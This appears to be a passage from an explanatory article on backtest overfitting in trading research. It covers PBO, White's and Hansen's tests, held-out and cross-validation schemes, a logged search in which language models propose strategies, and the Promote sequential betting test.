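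Bailey and colleagues tried the procedure on two simulated markets. The first was the random walk described earlier, where a search through 8,800 calendar rules found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The PBO was 55%. In the second, they raised the average return on the first five trading days of each month by a quarter of a daily standard deviation. A trader who knew this and held only on those days would have a true Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. The search found a rule that bought on the first day and held for four, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and the PBO was 13%. The PBO separated the two cases much better than the Sharpe ratios did. However, Bailey and colleagues also suggest rejecting any model with a PBO above 5%, a threshold that would have thrown out the real pattern.

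The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Bailey and colleagues put its error below one percentage point, but they treat the thousands of splits as independent when all of them rearrange the same 16 blocks. With two strategies of equal volatility, the winner of one half loses the other half only if the gap between the halves is larger than the overall gap between the strategies. The PBO is then roughly the ordinary p-value for the difference in their average returns. If both strategies are worthless, the PBO is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. More trials make it steadier, but an estimate from a single history is still noisy.

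The PBO uses ranks, so it depends on which strategies were tried. Adding very poor strategies lowers it, since almost any other strategy can beat them. A set of equally good strategies can have a high PBO even though any of them would be worth trading. The language model's search had a PBO of 1%, yet its winner's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 on held-out data. Gencay explains that the winner kept its rank among candidates that mostly lost money.

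### White's Reality Check and Hansen's test

The economist Halbert White published a different correction in 2000, the Reality Check. The analyst measures how much each rule beat a benchmark on average and takes the largest gain. To see how large a gain luck could produce, a program resamples the history in blocks of days, using the same days for every rule. It subtracts each rule's original average gain, so that any remaining gain is due to luck, and records the largest. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of resampled histories whose largest gain is at least as big as the one in the real data.

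Resampling the same days for every rule preserves the correlations between the rules, so the analyst does not need to estimate an effective number of trials. That estimate was far too low for the 500 similar strategies.

Poor rules make this test harder to pass. Subtracting a rule's average gain treats a rule that clearly lost money as though it had broken even, which gives it a chance of producing the largest gain in the resampled data. Peter Hansen's 2005 test divides each gain by its standard error, so that volatile rules do not dominate, and does not subtract the average loss from rules that did much worse than the benchmark. Suppose a search covers ten plausible rules and 990 hopeless ones, all independent. Hansen's threshold for the best t-statistic would be close to the one for ten rules, about 2.6. If all 1,000 rules counted in full, the threshold would be about 3.9.

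Sullivan and colleagues applied White's test to their 7,846 rules for the Dow. The best rule passed on data up to 1986 but did not earn a reliable profit over the next ten years, so passing a test that corrects for search does not show that a pattern will last.

Both tests need the returns of every rule the analyst tried. Nikolopoulos points out that in machine learning the number of rules tried is often hidden inside the tuning process, or has no clear value because each trial depends on earlier results.

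### Held-out data, used once or many times

Bailey and colleagues call held-out tests "unreliable and inaccurate" for investment back-tests and give five reasons. The analyst may already have used the data, since most market data is public. Even an analyst who has not used it knows roughly how markets behaved. The held-out sample is often too short. Holding out enough data to be useful means designing the strategy without the most recent years. A held-out test also does not account for how many trials came before it.

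The last objection does not hold when the held-out data is looked at only once, as the earlier simulations with up to 1,000 worthless rules showed. Nikolopoulos also proves a version of this for markets with nothing to predict, provided that the held-out period did not influence the choice of rule.

The estimate is fair only if the analyst reports it whatever its value. If analysts test worthless rules on two held-out years and publish only the positive Sharpe ratios, the published figures will average about 0.56.

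Repeated use does much more damage. Suppose an analyst has 20 worthless signals with independent returns and equal volatility. For each one, the analyst checks whether it made money over the two held-out years and reverses it if it did not. The standard error over two years is 0.71, so a portfolio of all 20 then has an average held-out Sharpe ratio of

$$\sqrt{20}\times 0.80\times 0.71 \approx 2.5.$$

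Picking the best of the 20 signals would give only about 1.3. The analyst received only 20 yes-or-no answers but used them to choose one of more than a million possible portfolios. Counting each look as one trial can therefore greatly understate the size of a search in which each decision builds on the last.

Computer scientists have developed ways to reuse held-out data safely. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, mention one that borrows methods from privacy research. The general idea is to add noise to each test result so that it reveals little about the particular sample. With only two years of returns, though, the results are already so noisy that they contain little useful information to spread across repeated tests.

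The objection about sample size is the hardest to overcome. Bailey and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a held-out test needs at least 1,000 observations in total, or about 20 years of data for a weekly strategy. A daily strategy would need only four years, but that still leaves a standard error of 0.5 on the Sharpe ratio.

### Walk-forward and cross-validation in a synthetic market

Cross-validation uses a history more fully than a walk-forward test. In the simplest form, the analyst divides the history into blocks and tests a model on each block after fitting it to all the others, including later ones. Purging removes any fitting data whose outcome overlaps in time with the test block. Combinatorial purged cross-validation holds out several blocks at a time, in every combination. Six blocks with two held out give 15 fits, and each block serves as test data five times. The analyst can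 arrange the results into five complete test histories, although all five come from the same returns.

*Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian, Norouzi and Seco, 2024) compared these schemes in a simulated market with changing volatility, price jumps, brief runs in one direction and switches between regimes. Combinatorial purged cross-validation had the lowest PBO and the best results on the Deflated Sharpe Ratio. Walk-forward testing was the worst at preventing false discoveries. Ordinary and purged cross-validation performed about equally well.

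This ranking probably depends heavily on the simulated market. When regimes recur, later data is as informative about a test block as earlier data, so a scheme that fits on both gains information without a matching drawback. But suppose relationships drift, so that a predictor's slope changes by an independent random amount each year, with variance $\delta^2$, and the predictor has variance 1. Ignoring estimation error, an analyst who forecasts with last year's slope loses $\delta^2$ of R-squared on average. A cross-validation test that averages the slopes from the years before and after loses only $\delta^2/2$, because the errors on the two sides partly cancel. The test would therefore show only half the loss that drift would cause in live trading.

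The same problem is worse when a pattern fades as traders discover it, because the fitting data would include later data that no trader could have seen at the time. Walk-forward testing uses data in the order a trader would have seen it, but it fits its early models on little data and produces only one test history.

The PBO and the Deflated Sharpe Ratio are noisy estimates with the faults described above, which limits their use for comparing schemes. In a simulation, a researcher can instead calculate each strategy's true Sharpe ratio and measure how far each scheme's estimate is from it. Repeating that comparison in simulated markets with recurring regimes, steady drift and decay would show where each scheme works best.

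### A search that recorded every trial

Most corrections fail in practice because nobody kept a full list of trials. Gencay built a system that keeps one automatically. A language model assembles strategies from a menu of approved inputs and rules, and a single program back-tests and logs each one. The menu contains no inputs that use future prices. The model receives results only for the design period, and the held-out period is not used until the search is over.

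The next table shows results for US shares, with 2017–2021 as the design period and 2022–2025 as the held-out period. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each proposed 100 strategies. Each passive holding counts as one trial.

| Strategy | Design Sharpe ratio | Held-out Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best find by GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
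| Best find by Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| Equal holdings of all shares | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Holding the S&P 500 fund SPY | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Planted strategy that sees tomorrow's return | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |

The best rule GPT-4.1 found was a contrarian one based on recent price moves and unusual trading volume. Survivorship bias, as well as luck in the search, may have contributed to its collapse. The sample came from a current list of companies and included only eight that left the market during the sample period. This bias makes a rule that buys shares after a fall look better than it is, and the effect should be stronger in the design period than in the held-out period.

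Gencay calls a strategy certified if the 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio lies above zero. With four held-out years, that requires a ratio of about 1, which even the passive holdings did not reach. The passive holdings were certified in another test, which used 39 funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies and nine held-out years, from 2017 to 2025. SPY had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), and equal holdings of all the funds had 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). The best strategy found by the language model had a ratio of 0.37 in the design period and −0.23 in the held-out years.

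Certification in this sense is evidence of a positive return, not of forecasting skill. SPY earned its return because share prices rose. Over the same nine years, neither a portfolio with random weights nor a well-known momentum strategy was certified. The random portfolio gained 23% and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, slightly better than the momentum strategy's 0.49.

The system did not certify any strategy discovered by a language model, but this does not show that they were all worthless. In five shorter searches, GPT-4.1 kept finding similar strategies, and all five winning strategies made money on held-out data. Their Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 were about the same as those of passive holdings. Their Deflated Sharpe Ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29, and four years of held-out data were too few to determine whether the strategies had any value.

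Even a complete log of the trials a computer ran can omit trials people made themselves. Gencay also tested his own trading system for gold and counted it as a single trial. The system combines trend rules, price patterns and exit conditions. Traders usually try many versions before settling on something this elaborate, and none of those attempts would appear in the log. The system's Sharpe ratio was 0.33 in the design period and −0.12 afterwards, while holding gold had a Sharpe ratio of 1.04.

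The planted strategy passed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test because its high score did not come from trying many rules. It also did well on held-out data because it still used the next day's return there. Corrections for search therefore do not detect leakage, and neither does a held-out test if the same leak affects both periods. The smaller leaks described earlier could pass the same tests with believable scores.

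Even with a restricted menu, a language model may still know things about 2022–2025 from its training text, but the poor held-out results suggest that such knowledge did not help much here.

### Testing a strategy every day

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio assumes that the analyst fixed the length of the test in advance. In practice, people watch a strategy and stop when the results look good. Benhamou and colleagues measured how this affects ordinary significance tests. They took 24 calendar rules, such as holding shares around the turn of the month, and removed any predictability by giving each day's returns a random sign. After the first 63 days, a program checked every rule each day and declared a discovery as soon as any p-value fell below 5%.

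This happened in 94.5% of 3,000 simulated histories, partly because many rules were tested. But even for the turn-of-month rule alone, daily checking produced a false discovery in about 23% of histories, because a score that drifts at random has many chances to cross a fixed threshold.

Their alternative, called Promote, treats evidence as winnings in a betting game. A bettor starts with one unit of imaginary money and each day stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the strategy. Let $Y_t$ be the strategy's return after costs, scaled and capped to lie between −1 and 1. The bettor's wealth after $n$ days is

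$$E_n = (1+\lambda Y_1)(1+\lambda Y_2)\cdots(1+\lambda Y_n).$$

If the strategy never has a positive expected score, every bet is fair or unfavourable. A bettor who starts with one unit and stops on reaching 20 will then have, on average, at most one unit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the analyst looks and whenever the analyst stops. Reaching 20 units is therefore valid evidence, at the 5% level, against the assumption that the strategy never has a positive expected score.

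To test many rules, the analyst splits the 5% error allowance between them. With 24 equal shares, each rule must turn one unit into $24\times20 = 480$. The analyst can add rules later based on earlier data, as long as the shares never total more than 5%. A new rule starts at one unit, and the returns that inspired it don't count. Dropping a rule does not free up its share, because the rule could already have reached its threshold.

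Promote made no false discoveries in the 3,000 null histories, while repeated ordinary tests made them in 94.5% of histories. Promote's rate was well below the permitted 5%, partly because trading costs made the rules' expected returns slightly negative. A second experiment was a harder test because it had no trading costs. In each run, an agent watched 32 series of coin flips and registered up to 12 that had recently done well. Repeated ordinary tests gave a false discovery in 93.1% of runs, compared with 18.4% for betting tests that gave every series the full 5% allowance and 1.8% for Promote.

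This protection causes delay. Benhamou and colleagues planted gains of different sizes in the turn-of-month rule and followed each history for 2,868 trading days (just over 11 years).

| Planted gain per year, before costs | Histories in which Promote found it | Median wait when it did |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 days |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 days |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 days |
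| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 days |

Promote missed the planted gain of 14.4% a year, which is very large, in three histories out of ten. In the rest, it took a median of about nine years to find it. If the funds together had a volatility of 18% a year, the gain would correspond to a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 after costs. By that estimate, an ordinary test run once at the end and corrected for 24 rules would find the gain in about 98% of histories.

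Some of this delay comes from the size of the bets, not the betting method. Promote averages five fixed stakes, the largest 35% of wealth, and scales returns by nearly the largest daily move in 2006–2010, which includes the financial crisis. With ideal stakes, the wait would be roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so raising the gain from 19.2% to 28.8% would shorten it by 56%. The actual reduction was 40%. Larger stakes would probably find strong patterns sooner, but the analyst would have to set them before seeing the test data.

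On real returns from January 2015 to May 2026, Promote approved none of the 24 rules. The highest wealth any rule reached was 1.93 units, and approval required 480. This result is weak evidence about whether Promote can find good rules, because only two of the 24 had positive average returns after costs, and the better one earned less than 0.1% a year. Repeated ordinary testing approved a January rule for industry portfolios in 2016, which lost 0.9% a year over the full test period.

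Approval would not have shown that a rule still worked. The test rejects the claim that the rule's expected score was never positive after registration. That claim is false for a rule that was profitable for several years and then stopped being so. The rule's earlier winnings stay in its total, so the total could reach 480 after the pattern had disappeared.

Checking whether a pattern persists requires a new test that starts at one unit and uses only later returns. Each new test needs its own share of the error allowance, or repeated testing would bring back the original problem. Under a schedule that Benhamou and colleagues suggest, wealth in the fifth test of one of the 24 rules would have to reach about 19,700 units. Because wealth compounds, that takes about 60% longer than reaching 480 at the same rate of growth. For an edge that took nine years to confirm the first time, the answer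 could easily come too late to be useful.
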